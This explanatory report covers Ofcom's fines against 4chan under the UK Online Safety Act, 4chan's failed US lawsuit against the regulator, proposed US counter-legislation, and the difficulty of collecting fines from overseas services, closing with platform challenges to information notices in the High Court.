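# Ofcom's 2025 fine on 4chan and whether UK rules can reach overseas AI services

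## What did Ofcom fine 4chan for, and what gave it the power?

On 13 October 2025 Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring two legally binding requests for information. It was the first fine under the Online Safety Act, a 2023 law that covers online services with users in the UK, whatever country the provider operates from. Ofcom has enforced the Act's main duties since 2025. A Delaware company, 4chan Community Support LLC, runs 4chan, where people post images and text, usually anonymously. 4chan refused to pay the fine and has sued Ofcom in Washington.

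The fine would be small for most companies, but the case matters because 4chan has so little in Britain that a regulator could act against. Judge Rudolph Contreras, whose opinion in the American lawsuit Reason excerpted in September 2026, recorded the company's statement that it has no presence, operations or infrastructure outside the United States. An AI provider can be in the same position, so the dispute is also an early test of how far UK rules reach.

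### Which services the Act covers

The duties at issue fall on "user-to-user services", meaning internet services where one user can come across content that another user has posted, uploaded or generated there. A message board fits that definition squarely (a chatbot that answers one person at a time fits it less easily). The service must also have "links with the United Kingdom". Section 4 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* sets out three such links, and any one of them is enough:

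- the service has a "significant number" of UK users;
- UK users are one of its target markets, or the only one;
- people in the UK can use the service, and there are reasonable grounds for thinking that what its users post poses a "material risk of significant harm" to them.

The provider's place of incorporation and the location of its servers play no part in the test.

Parliament put no figure on "significant number", and Ofcom has not supplied one. Ofcom's *Provisional Decision* (2025), sent to 4chan two months before the fine, interprets the phrase as a number that is material "in the nature and context of the service in question", which need not be large. When representatives of another website, Tattle Life, later asked for a definition, Ofcom replied in *Request for information* (2025) that it has no standard one and considers jurisdiction case by case. Foreign providers therefore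 have no set threshold to stay under.

4chan clearly had a significant number of UK users. It told advertisers that it had more than 20 million unique visitors a month and that 7% of its users were British, or about 1.4 million people. Ofcom also had an estimate from Similarweb, a firm that measures web traffic, of between about 265,000 and 360,000 UK users a month over the year to June 2025. 4chan's figure is four or five times higher, but Ofcom did not try to reconcile the two. On its reading it did not need to, because it considered an audience in the hundreds of thousands significant in itself. The law firm Katten reports in *Lessons Learnt from Ofcom's First Enforcement of the Online Safety Act* that Ofcom's final decision relied on 4chan's own 7% figure and on the fact that Britons were the site's second largest national audience.

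Ofcom used the same sales page as evidence that the UK was a target market, since 4chan was offering advertisers access to its British readers. Ofcom also cited the risk of significant harm, but in the provisional decision it gave reasons only for its findings on user numbers and target market.

Risk of harm counts for more with small sites, and a foreign service with fewer than a thousand British users can fall under the Act. The law firm Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA* describes how Ofcom also fined Im.ge, a file-sharing service with an estimated 855 UK users a month. Child protection organisations had identified child sexual abuse material on Im.ge, and Ofcom concluded that the service presented a material risk of significant harm to people in the UK.

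4chan argued that Ofcom has no jurisdiction over an American company with no physical presence in the UK. Ofcom rejected this in its final decision. The blogger Alec Muffett, who thinks the Act is badly drafted and overreaching, published extracts from the reasoning. Ofcom cited section 204(1), under which a user-to-user service includes one provided from outside the UK, and concluded that the Act "expressly anticipates that it will have extra-territorial effect". It said the duties cover how a provider designs and runs its service for people in the UK, and how the service affects them, but not its use in other countries. On that view, 4chan would have to check the age of a visitor in Leeds but not one in Ohio.

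The limit is harder to apply to a demand for documents. Any records 4chan had were presumably in the United States, and section 204(2) lets Ofcom require documents from outside the UK.

### How an information notice works

The Online Safety Act requires every user-to-user service within its scope to carry out an illegal content risk assessment, which sets out in writing how likely its users are to encounter illegal material, and to keep a record of it. The first assessments were due by 16 March 2025. Providers keep the record in their own files, and Ofcom has to ask for it because it cannot tell from a website's public pages whether the company has considered illegal material.

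Under section 100, Ofcom can issue an information notice demanding any information it needs for its online safety work, from providers and from other people who appear to hold it, as long as the demand is proportionate to the intended use. Ofcom must put the notice in writing and say what it wants, why, in what form and by when, and what the consequences of ignoring it are. Section 102(8) requires the recipient to comply. Ofcom can fine a recipient who doesn't, and failing to comply is also a criminal offence. 4chan's lawyers told the American court that the April 2025 notice contained a warning of up to two years in prison.

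Ofcom's second notice to 4chan, the 15-page *Final legal notice requiring the provision of specified information under Section 100* (2025), contains only two questions. Ofcom first asked for 4chan's qualifying worldwide revenue for its latest complete accounting period. This is the money the service brings in anywhere in the world, and Ofcom uses it to work out the maximum fine. Ofcom also asked how 4chan had calculated the figure, with a breakdown by source (donations, subscriptions, advertising) and supporting financial statements. 4chan had 15 days to respond. If it did not hold the figures, it could explain why and give an estimate, but it could not refuse because they were commercially sensitive.

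When a provider does not comply, Ofcom has to go through two more stages before it can fine the provider. If it has reasonable grounds for believing that the provider has broken a duty, it issues a provisional notice of contravention, which sets out its reasons and the fine it proposes, and gives the provider time to object. If Ofcom still finds a breach after considering any objections, it issues its final finding, called a confirmation decision, which can include a fixed fine, a daily penalty and a list of steps that the provider must take.

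### From the first email to the fine

Ofcom first wrote to 4chan on 27 March 2025. Its supervision team offered an introductory meeting, explained that it considered the site within the Act's scope, and warned that it would soon request the risk assessment. It repeated the offer on 8 April and again received no reply. Ofcom sent the formal notice on 14 April, with a deadline of 29 April. On 30 April it wrote to tell 4chan that it had missed the deadline.

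On 10 June Ofcom opened an investigation into the unanswered notice, the risk assessment and 4chan's wider duties on illegal content. It said it had received complaints about possible illegal content and activity on the board. Ofcom sent the notice about revenue on 16 June, and 4chan missed that deadline too.

All of this had gone by email. The two notices went to addresses that 4chan publishes for advertisers, the press and business partners. The Act lets Ofcom serve a notice on a published email address and treats it as served 48 hours later unless someone proves otherwise. On 9 July Ofcom also sent copies to Capitol Services, the firm that accepts legal documents for 4chan in Delaware. Capitol Services replied the same day that it had forwarded them to its contact at 4chan. That reply makes it hard to believe that nobody at 4chan knew, though the company has since argued that Ofcom never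 served it properly.

Ofcom issued the provisional notice on 12 August and gave 4chan two weeks to respond. By Ofcom's account, 4chan did respond this time, objecting to the method of service and citing the First Amendment. It sued on 27 August. In its confirmation decision of 13 October, Ofcom found two breaches of section 102(8), one for each notice, and ordered 4chan to supply the risk assessment record and the revenue figures immediately.

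That day Ofcom (2025) announced a fine of £20,000, due by 13 November, plus £100 a day from 14 October until 4chan answered or 60 days had passed. The 60 days ended on 12 December without an answer. In March 2026 Ofcom confirmed, in a letter headed *Freedom of Information request* (2026), that it had imposed the full £6,000 in daily penalties. The total for 2025 is therefore £26,000.

Some press reports wrongly put the fine at £20,000 a day, which would have come to £1.2 million over 60 days. The Record's *UK fines 4chan over noncompliance with Online Safety Act* gives the correct figures.

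### Why the sum was so small

The Act caps a fine at £18 million, or at 10% of the provider's qualifying worldwide revenue if that comes to more. The 10% figure is greater only when revenue exceeds £180 million, so the maximum for a small company is £18 million. 4chan's £26,000 fine was about 0.14% of that.

Ofcom explained the £20,000 fine at length in its provisional decision and kept the amount in its confirmation decision. It called the failure inherently serious because, without the risk assessment record, it could not judge whether 4chan was protecting anyone from illegal content. It also counted the company's refusal to engage against it. Other factors favoured a lower fine. Slaughter and May report that the confirmation decision treats 4chan as a "small to medium" service, and the provisional decision noted that 4chan had no earlier breaches and had saved almost nothing by not replying.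 Ofcom set one fine for both failures because it had asked about revenue only to set a penalty for the first failure to respond. There was no earlier fine of this kind under the Act to compare, so Ofcom looked at its fines for similar failures in the other industries it regulates.

Ofcom had to set the fine without knowing what 4chan earns. It could find no reliable revenue figures, and the company, which had them, was refusing to answer. It is impossible to tell from the published reasoning whether the missing figures made the fine lower or higher.

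Under Ofcom's penalty guidelines, the central purpose of a fine is deterrence, and it should be large enough that breaking the law is not more profitable than obeying it. The 2025 fine had no visible effect on 4chan. It may have affected other providers more, by showing them that Ofcom would fine a company for failing to reply to it.

### The fines of March 2026

The October decision concerned only 4chan's failure to respond to Ofcom. Ofcom had made no finding about the material on the board or about whether 4chan had ever assessed its risks, and was still investigating both. Once the Act's child protection duties took effect, Ofcom also began investigating whether 4chan was keeping children away from pornography.

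Ofcom issued a second provisional notice on 12 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications published confirmation decision against 4chan*. On 19 March, it announced three further fines totalling £520,000 for breaches of the safety duties themselves (*4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography*, 2026). Ofcom found that 4chan had no highly effective age checks, had not carried out a suitable and sufficient illegal content risk assessment, and had no terms of service explaining how it protects people from illegal content.

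| Date of decision | Breach | Section of the Act | Fixed fine | Daily penalty | Most the daily penalty could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2025 | No answer to two information notices | 102(8) | £20,000 | £100 | £6,000 |
| 19 March 2026 | No highly effective age checks | 12 | £450,000 | £500 | £30,000 |
| 19 March 2026 | No suitable illegal content risk assessment | 9(2) | £50,000 | £200 | £12,000 |
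| 19 March 2026 | Nothing in the terms of service on protection from illegal content | 10(5) | £20,000 | £100 | £6,000 |

4chan had until 2 April 2026 to correct all three failures. According to Ofcom's running record of the case, *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025), new daily penalties totalling £800 a day would run from 3 April until 4chan complied, or until 1 June at the latest. The limit was again 60 days, so these penalties could add at most £48,000.

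The age-check fine is more than 22 times the one for ignoring the notices. Ofcom had indicated in an earlier case that it may impose higher penalties where a failure exposes children to harmful content. Slaughter and May list two other age-check fines of similar or greater size, £800,000 for Kick Online Entertainment and £1 million for AVS Group. Ofcom fined a third company, Itai Tech, only £50,000 for the same kind of failure, apparently because the company blocked UK visitors soon after the investigation began.

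The 2025 fine also required Ofcom to show only that it had served 4chan with a notice and received no reply, whereas for the 2026 fines it had to judge how 4chan runs its service without the company's records, which 4chan had never supplied.

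## Why did 4chan refuse, and what did the American court decide?

In August 2025, while the fine was still a proposal, 4chan announced that it would not pay. Its lawyer, Preston Byrne, told the BBC that Ofcom's notices "create no legal obligations in the United States", according to The Express Tribune's *4chan refuses UK online safety fines as lawyer cites US free speech* (2025). Byrne represents 4chan without charge and campaigns for the GRANITE Act, a bill in Congress against foreign censorship that grew out of a proposal on his blog. This makes him a partisan source, but his posts contain the fullest public account of the company's reasons.

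### 4chan's objections and Ofcom's replies

4chan's most basic objection is that it has no presence in Britain and so is not bound by British law. SCL's *Ofcom fines 4chan £450,000 for not protecting children* quotes Byrne as saying in March 2026 that the company was "breaking no law" in the only country where it operates. Ofcom had already rejected that argument in its final decision. When it announced the March fines, it added the comparison that toy makers, wherever they are based, may not sell unsafe toys to British children.

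Byrne (2025), in *The Ofcom Files*, cites the constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings, who said that Parliament could make it an offence to smoke in the streets of Paris. Byrne argues that Parliament can claim any power it likes, but the claim has no effect abroad. The comparison is a little unfair to Ofcom, because a smoking ban in Paris would govern French people in France, while Ofcom says its rules cover only British users. Ofcom's claim isn't unusual either. Taylor Wessing's *4chan and kiwifarms plead the first the fourth and the fifth amendments* (2025) points out that the equivalent EU and Australian laws reach about as far, and American competition law also applies to some foreign conduct that affects the American market. Byrne's argument is stronger on enforcement, because a broad claim of jurisdiction doesn't give a regulator a way to collect money in another country.

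4chan also objects to the way Ofcom delivered its notices. Under a mutual legal assistance treaty, a government can ask another country's authorities to obtain evidence from a company there. A British request would go through American officials and, if the company resisted, an American court. Ofcom instead emailed 4chan directly, and says section 208 of the Act allows this. That may settle the matter in Britain, but an American court could still apply its own standard of fair notice if Ofcom asked it for help. The treaty covers criminal matters, so it is also unclear whether Ofcom could have used it for a regulatory request.

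The constitutional objections rest on three amendments. The First Amendment protects speech from government interference, and Byrne says it gives official censors no say in what Americans host. He argues that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures, protects a company's confidential documents from demands no judge has approved. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to incriminate themselves, and he says the notices required 4chan to give up that protection.

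Ofcom rejected the First Amendment argument in its final decision. Katten reports that Ofcom said the amendment binds the US government and not overseas bodies, so it does not limit Ofcom's powers under the Act. The same answer would apply to the Fourth and Fifth Amendments. It is a good answer in Britain, but it would not help Ofcom in an American court, because American judges have to follow the US Constitution whoever asks them to enforce a fine.

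The three claims differ in strength even under American law. The Supreme Court has held since 1906 that a corporation has no right against self-incrimination, so a company like 4chan has little basis for a Fifth Amendment claim. American agencies also routinely demand business records without a warrant, although the recipient can normally ask a court to review the demand before it faces a penalty. The First Amendment claim is the most serious, though it is weaker against a request for revenue figures than against rules about what users may post or see.

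4chan also relies on Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. That defence fits the October 2025 fine poorly, because Ofcom imposed the fine for two unanswered requests, not for anything a user wrote. Section 230 would matter more if Ofcom fined 4chan for failing to remove illegal posts. In Britain, Ofcom can again reply that an American statute does not limit a British regulator.

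Byrne and Muffett accuse Ofcom of inconsistency because it dismissed American law when 4chan relied on it but "fully reserved" its own rights under American law, including immunity from being sued. The two positions are compatible. Ofcom made its decision under British law, but once 4chan sued it in Washington, American law determined whether the court could hear the case.

### The lawsuit

4chan and Lolcow LLC, the company behind Kiwi Farms, filed the suit on 27 August 2025. Kiwi Farms is a discussion forum that had also received demands from Ofcom, and it had at first blocked British visitors to stay outside the Act. 404 Media's *4chan and Kiwi Farms Sue the UK Over its Age Verification Law* describes the two as "notorious troll sites", and both call themselves "controversial" in their court papers.

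The companies asked the court to declare that Ofcom's actions were inconsistent with the US Constitution, and to issue permanent injunctions stopping it from enforcing the Act against them. They did not ask for damages. When they sued, Ofcom had not yet confirmed the first fine.

Ofcom filed a motion to dismiss on 1 December. It argued that the court had no power to hear the case because Ofcom is "a foreign state entity that is entitled to immunity" (MLex, *4chan lacks jurisdiction to sue foreign regulator in US, UK's Ofcom says*, 2025). The companies filed their opposition on 29 December, and Ofcom replied on 16 January 2026 (Katten, *Dear Ofcom, your case is legally void and will make excellent hamster*).

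The motion relied on the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, a 1976 US law. R Street's *What Congress Can Learn From the GRANITE Act* explains that this law is the only basis on which an American court can hear a case against a foreign state. The court must presume that the state is immune, and the plaintiff must bring the case within one of a few narrow exceptions. This immunity also covers a state's agencies and other "instrumentalities".

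4chan and Kiwi Farms relied on the exception for commercial activity, which lets people sue a foreign government when it trades like a business. Ofcom's funding looks commercial because it comes partly from fees paid by the firms it regulates. But under the 1976 law, courts must look at the nature of an activity, not its purpose. In a 1992 case against Argentina, the Supreme Court held that issuing bonds was commercial because private companies issue bonds too, even though Argentina had issued them to manage a national currency crisis. A private company can also charge fees, but it cannot order a stranger to hand over documents under threat of a fine or prison, which was the conduct 4chan was suing over.

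### Why the judge dismissed the case

Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026. He accepted that Ofcom is sufficiently part of the British state to have immunity. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that he rejected the commercial activity argument because he found that Ofcom had been acting as a regulator, not as a private business ordinarily does. Without an exception to immunity, the court had no jurisdiction and could not consider the constitutional claims.

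The companies also argued that it would be perverse to let Ofcom threaten Americans with fines and arrest while remaining "utterly immune" from an American court. In the passages that Reason published, Contreras gave two answers. The first was that the decision belongs to Congress, which could allow such suits within constitutional limits but has not.

His second answer was that the companies were using the court "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield to protect themselves". They were trying to stop a foreign regulator before it had asked any American court for anything. If Ofcom ever asks one to make 4chan pay, 4chan can raise its constitutional objections as a defence. Immunity would not defeat those objections, because it protects a state from being sued and does not entitle it to win a case it brings itself.

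Contreras thought Ofcom would probably have to come to America to collect the money, since the companies say they have nothing abroad. 4chan's main objection to Ofcom's authority is that it has no presence in Britain, and this also helped explain why 4chan could do without an injunction.

Waiting still has drawbacks for 4chan, because the fines stand in Britain and the company has no American ruling to use against them. Contreras noted that 4chan could challenge Ofcom through the British legal system, where the Act provides for appeals to a specialist court, the Upper Tribunal. An appeal would be awkward because 4chan denies that Britain has jurisdiction over it. It could also weaken 4chan's position in the United States, where courts are less receptive to objections to a foreign court's jurisdiction from a party that chose to argue its case in that court.

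Ofcom welcomed the dismissal and said it could now continue its work under UK law. Contreras expressed "no view" on whether the regulator had violated any American's rights, so the ruling does not endorse Ofcom's work.

### Could Ofcom collect in an American court?

The ruling's only binding conclusion is that Ofcom was immune from this suit. Contreras also discussed what might happen if Ofcom tried to collect the fine. Those remarks favour 4chan, but he did not need them to reach his decision, and no later court has to follow them. Byrne (2026), who is 4chan's lawyer and a campaigner for GRANITE, quotes them at length in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* and concludes that Ofcom can expect "a very chilly reception".

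Contreras observed that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution. He cited *Matusevitch v. Telnikoff*, a 1995 decision of the same Washington court. One Russian émigré had won £240,000 from another in an English libel case about a letter to a newspaper. The American court refused to enforce the award because English libel law gave the writer much less protection than the First Amendment does. Congress adopted the same approach in the 2010 SPEECH Act, which bars American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards. The act covers only defamation, so it would not apply to Ofcom's fines.

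The 1995 case helps 4chan less than Byrne suggests. It was a dispute between two private people, so sovereign immunity did not arise. The judgment was for something a person had written, whereas Ofcom's first fine was for failing to respond. Byrne also says that the companies are right about the Constitution, but Contreras made his remark conditional on that, and no court has decided whether they are.

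The judge also wrote that American courts do not necessarily have to enforce foreign penalties, even ones compatible with the Constitution, and this remark may help 4chan more. The rule is an old one, and in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892) the Supreme Court explained that a law is penal for this purpose if it punishes an offence against the public rather than compensating a private person. The model law on foreign money judgments that most American states have adopted also excludes fines and penalties.

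Ofcom's fines look penal by that test. They go to the state, not to an injured user, and Ofcom's own guidelines give deterrence as the central purpose of the fines. An American court could therefore refuse to enforce them without ruling on free speech. Byrne says that neither side had briefed this point, so Ofcom has not yet had to answer it in court. Ofcom might argue that the rule allows courts to refuse but does not require it, or that a regulatory fine differs from a criminal penalty.

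The court thus left open whether Ofcom's demands violate the First, Fourth or Fifth Amendment, and whether anyone can collect the fines in America. 4chan appears not to have appealed. The usual 30-day deadline for appeals in federal civil cases would have expired in mid-October 2026. On 20 October Byrne wrote that the case was over "for all practical purposes", without mentioning an appeal.

### The GRANITE and HOMEFRONT bills

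4chan has had political support in Washington since before it sued. Reason (2026) reported that in July 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, accused British regulators of threatening to censor the American platforms Reddit and Rumble. The next month, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, warned technology companies that they could break American law if they censored Americans or weakened their privacy to satisfy a foreign government. Hugo notes in *4chan Challenges Ofcom’s Jurisdiction under the UK’s Online Safety Act* that the warning named the Act. Prime Minister Keir Starmer had already assured President Trump at the White House that Britain did not want to "reach across" to American citizens. Byrne says the 4chan fine broke that assurance, while Ofcom maintains that its rules concern only people in the UK.

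Late in 2025 Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, said the federal government was working on its own version of GRANITE. Supporters first sought state laws. A Wyoming bill appeared on 30 January 2026, 104 days after Byrne first published the idea on his blog (Byrne, 2025, *The GRANITE Act*, later update). A state can bar its own courts from enforcing foreign censorship orders, but it cannot change a federal immunity law. R Street, a free-market think tank, concluded that a suit under the Wyoming bill would almost certainly fail as soon as the foreign government claimed immunity.

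Representative Michael Rulli, an Ohio Republican, introduced the federal bill on 27 August 2026, less than three weeks before Contreras ruled. Its supporters include R Street and NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, according to Byrne (2026), in *America Strikes Back Against Foreign Censors With The Rulli GRANITE Act*. NetChoice describes three main changes:

- American courts could not enforce a judgment, fine, order or demand made under a "foreign censorship law", including a law that forces disclosures in a way that chills speech.
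- An American facing such a judgment could ask a federal court to declare it unenforceable.
- Foreign states seeking to collect on such judgments would lose their immunity.

The ban on enforcement would mostly turn the judge's passing remarks into a firm rule. R Street's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* describes it as extending the SPEECH Act from defamation to censorship in general. The loss of immunity would be a bigger change, because it would remove the obstacle that ended 4chan's case. Its effect would depend on when a state counts as "seeking to collect". If a state had to go to an American court to count, a company that sued when it faced only a proposed fine, as 4chan did, might still lose.

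The United States also faces a risk, since other countries could respond by allowing lawsuits against American agencies. President Obama gave that reason in 2016 for vetoing a bill to let victims of terrorism sue foreign states, but Congress overrode his veto.

The HOMEFRONT Act, from Warren Davidson, another Ohio Republican, addresses the same immunity. To support the bill, Davidson's office cites Ofcom's confirmation in April 2026 that it had sent 197 information notices to businesses with US addresses. The office says almost all of them quietly complied. Byrne counts only four platforms that refused, all of them his clients, though he has an interest in showing how much pressure American companies are under.

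Neither bill appears to have become law. On 20 October 2026 Byrne was still calling on Congress to pass GRANITE. Any bill not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

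## What can Ofcom do when an overseas service will not pay?

Ofcom must give a company at least 28 days to pay a fine. It can then pursue an unpaid fine as a debt, but its chances of recovering the money depend heavily on whether the company owns anything in the UK. Oliver Griffiths (2026), who runs Ofcom's online safety work, described both situations in a letter to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 6 October 2026.

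### Collecting the debt

If a company has UK assets, Ofcom can ask a UK court for a judgment confirming that the company owes the money. It can then get court orders that let bailiffs seize and sell the assets. Griffiths calls this relatively straightforward, and it should work against the biggest technology companies, which usually have property in Britain.

Where a company has no UK assets, Ofcom has to find out who is behind it and what they own, often with help from foreign law enforcement agencies and private specialists. It also needs someone to serve court papers on. It may then have to persuade an overseas court to recognise a British judgment. Griffiths says some providers have deliberately made this difficult, for example by incorporating in places where the company register reveals little. AVS Group, the pornography company that Ofcom fined £1 million, may be hard to trace. The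 law firm Lewis Silkin cites a BBC report that the publishing platform behind AVS's sites uses an address in Belize that other companies appear to share.

4chan is much easier to find, since it has an agent in Delaware and a lawyer, Byrne, who answers Ofcom in public. When Ofcom sent payment details and again demanded the £520,000 fine imposed in March 2026, Byrne replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*. The obstacle to collecting the fine is that American courts can refuse to enforce foreign penalties.

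Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, gave evidence to a House of Commons committee on 20 October. In the passage that Byrne quotes, she said that if foreign courts "try and get in our way", Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it could not recover the money. She was describing what would happen if a foreign court refused, and there is no sign that Ofcom has yet asked an American court to enforce a fine, so Byrne goes too far in calling this an admission of defeat. Griffiths says Ofcom has started work on the debts of every company that has missed its deadline.

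Ofcom has disclosed little about what the 4chan case has cost. It said in a freedom of information reply of 17 April 2026 that the investigation had taken between 0.9 and 2.6 "FTE staff hours" a month from July 2025 to March 2026. The figure probably refers to the number of full-time equivalent (FTE) staff, since read literally it would mean that Ofcom worked on the case for less than three hours a month. Ofcom withheld the total cost. In an earlier reply it had also withheld the cost of defending the American lawsuit, saying that disclosure would weaken its position in negotiating fees with law firms. A year of federal litigation would normally cost far more than the £26,000 that 4chan owes for 2025.

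Ofcom also said in its April reply that it held no risk assessment or strategy document on whether it could collect fines from overseas companies without UK assets. It did hold legal advice on the question, which it kept confidential. In July it refused a much broader request about the cost and value of pursuing such fines, saying that answering would have taken more than the 18 hours of work that the law requires (Ofcom, *Fines collected from outside the UK*, 2026).

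### How much Ofcom has collected

By 6 October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Only two providers had paid, and their fines came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total.

Fines averaged about £640,000 per provider, but only about £68,000 for the two providers that paid. Ofcom has therefore had some success collecting small fines and almost none collecting large ones. The 2% figure may be a little unfair to Ofcom, because some of the latest fines might not have been due when Griffiths wrote. He also notes that Ofcom started with small, mostly overseas services that posed specific risks, and expects larger companies to be more likely to pay. There is little evidence on that yet. Ofcom opened its first formal investigation into Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, only in October 2026.

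Dawes told the Commons committee that nine fines remained unpaid, that four of the sites had blocked UK visitors and that three were running unchanged, according to a report by the political website Guido Fawkes quoted in Tsai (2026), *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*. The report refers to eleven fines, but the numbers fit the eleven providers in Griffiths's letter.

The remaining two providers that had not paid fell into neither group and may have changed their services. Kick Online Entertainment could be one of them. *Ofcom steps up Online Safety Act enforcement* (Antoniou, 2026) reports that the company introduced age checks that met Ofcom's standard. Its £800,000 fine is several times larger than the total Ofcom had collected by October.

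### Changed behaviour without payment

On 4 September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000, of which £700,000 was for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring an information notice. Ofcom began the headline of its announcement with the news that the site had now introduced age checks. Even if the provider never pays, British children will be better protected than if it had paid without introducing them.

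Ofcom's leaders want people to judge it by results of this kind. Its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that the aim was "not just fines or keeping score" but changed behaviour, according to the transcript in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026). This measure is convenient for a regulator that has collected so little in fines, but it fits the Act's purpose of making services safer for people in the UK.

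It is harder to tell how much of the change came from the fines. In August 2026 Ofcom reported on a group of services hosting material about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and graphic violence. After Ofcom began examining them, seven blocked UK visitors and two added age checks, while three failed to engage and received warning letters (Howse, *Seven harmful-content sites block UK access following Ofcom scrutiny*, 2026). An investigation seems to have been enough for most of them. The prospect of a fine may still have helped, but it will help less if companies learn that they can safely ignore fines. In February 2026 Ofcom fined 8579 LLC, a pornography company that was still breaking the rules, more than it fined Kick, and threatened it with another £1,000 a day. Larger fines and daily penalties put little pressure on a company that doesn't expect to pay them.

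Many services have responded by geo-blocking, or refusing visitors whose internet address is in the UK. The provider of fapello.com did this in July 2026, when Ofcom fined it £630,000. In October 2025, Ofcom closed four investigations into file-sharing sites because they had blocked UK users. DLA Piper (2025) reports that Ofcom continued to monitor whether people in the UK could reach those sites, and could reopen the cases.

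Geo-blocking helps Ofcom by quickly reducing the number of British people who see harmful material. But British users lose the whole service, including its lawful content, and the provider can remove the block at any time. Users can also get round the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country. Figueiredo (2025), in *UK online safety watchdog's pragmatic enforcement stance leaves room for doubt*, reports that Ofcom itself said geo-blocking was no "silver bullet".

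Geo-blocking the UK doesn't cancel a fine for earlier breaches, though it can make the fine harder to enforce. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Snatches Defeat From the Jaws of Victory on the SaSu Case*, describes another of his American clients, a suicide forum that has blocked the whole of the UK and refuses to pay unless an American court recognises the fine. Once a service has blocked UK users, Ofcom also loses the grounds for its strongest measure.

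### Cutting a service off in the UK

Business disruption measures are court orders against third parties, so they can work even when the service itself ignores Ofcom. The Act provides for two main kinds:

- A service restriction order applies to firms that help a service operate or earn money, such as payment companies, advertising firms and search engines. The court can require them to stop dealing with it.
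- An access restriction order applies to firms that control how people reach a service, such as internet providers and app stores. The court can require them to block it for UK users.

The second kind is a last resort. Ofcom has to show that a service restriction order has failed to prevent significant harm to people in the UK, or would be unlikely to prevent it.

For either kind of order, Ofcom must show that the provider has broken a duty under the Act and is still breaking it. Usually the provider will also have ignored a confirmation decision, although Ofcom can apply earlier if the risk to people in the UK is serious enough. The court must then decide whether the order is proportionate to that risk, taking into account the rights of everyone affected, including the service's users.

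Ofcom therefore cannot apply to block a site solely because it has not paid a fine, as *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026) states. These orders are meant to stop ongoing harm, whereas a fine punishes a past breach. If a pornography site adds proper age checks or blocks UK visitors, its breach is over, even if it still owes the whole fine.

4chan has not geo-blocked the UK, and its breaches appear to be continuing. The deadline for correcting the failures Ofcom found in March 2026 passed on 2 April. If 4chan still has no age checks, it is breaking a duty and ignoring a confirmation decision, which are the usual grounds for an order. Its failure to answer two information notices is also a continuing breach, but Ofcom would find it harder to show that this puts anyone in the UK at risk.

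There is no public sign that Ofcom has applied for an order against 4chan. On 20 October, Byrne wrote that Ofcom "may also seek to block" the site. Griffiths's letter and the July explainer describe business disruption measures only as something Ofcom can apply for, and mention no order against any service. In December 2025 an MP asked how many websites internet providers had blocked for breaking the Act, and the minister Kanishka Narayan replied by describing Ofcom's powers (*Internet*, 2025). Ofcom already has the confirmation decision it would need for an order against 4chan, and it has not explained why it has held back.

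An order could not take 4chan down worldwide and would not collect any of the fine. Byrne says a VPN would easily defeat a block. That is true for anyone who bothers to use one, but a block could still keep out casual visitors. The effect on 4chan's income would probably be small if only about 7% of its users are British. Byrne says his client has already "priced that in" and accepts the UK's sovereign right to block the site, as long as 4chan doesn't have to help.

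### The extra powers Ofcom has suggested

The Lords committee asked Ofcom how Parliament could strengthen these measures. Griffiths replied with five ideas:

| Situation | Law now | Ofcom's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| The breach has ended | Ofcom cannot apply for an order | Allow pre-emptive orders against services that have geo-blocked or closed but could easily return |
| The provider has not paid a fine | Non-payment is not enough by itself | Make non-payment alone a ground for an order |
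| Ofcom wants an interim order | It must show that a breach is likely and that the harm is too serious to wait for the full investigation | Require only grounds to suspect a breach, together with urgency and a risk of serious harm to the public interest |
| Copies of a blocked site appear | The Act does not expressly provide for orders that expand to cover them | Say clearly that Ofcom can get such "dynamic" orders without returning to court each time |
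| A case is urgent | Business disruption measures have to go through a court | Let Ofcom itself order a provider to take temporary action |

The second idea deals most directly with unpaid fines. A company that has added age checks and wants to keep its British customers would risk losing them if it didn't pay. The change would put much less pressure on a service that has already geo-blocked the UK and has no British income to lose, and its main value in that case would be to discourage others. An order for non-payment could also cut British users off from a site that now obeys the safety rules, which would be hard to justify as protecting them from harm.

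Byrne objects most strongly to making interim orders easier to obtain. He calls them "more or less unilateral censorship powers" that would let Ofcom block foreign sites before starting an enforcement process, and says Parliament has already rejected them. This is exaggerated, because the Act already provides for interim orders and a judge would still have to approve each one under Ofcom's proposal. But the change would be substantial. Griffiths says Ofcom currently needs about as much evidence for an interim order as for a full one, and under the new test a court could disrupt a service on suspicion.

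The fifth idea comes closer to a unilateral power, since Ofcom would not need a court. Griffiths says it would need limits and safeguards. It would also do little against 4chan, because it depends on an order to the provider, and 4chan has ignored every such order so far.

In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, the lawyer Graham Smith (2026) objects more broadly to calls for a tougher Act. He warns against giving Ofcom a "litigation-proof cudgel" to use on any technology company that displeases it. He argues that companies should be able to predict what the law requires of them, and that users' freedom of expression is also at stake. His argument is about the Act as a whole, but it applies especially to orders based on suspicion or made after a breach has ended.

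### Why Meta, TikTok and X went to a British court

In February 2026 Ofcom sent information notices to Meta, TikTok and X. It wanted detailed figures on how they moderate content, including how many posts they had removed or made less visible and how many users had seen harmful material. The companies challenged the notices in the High Court in London. X said the request was the most burdensome it had received from any regulator and would cost it millions of pounds.

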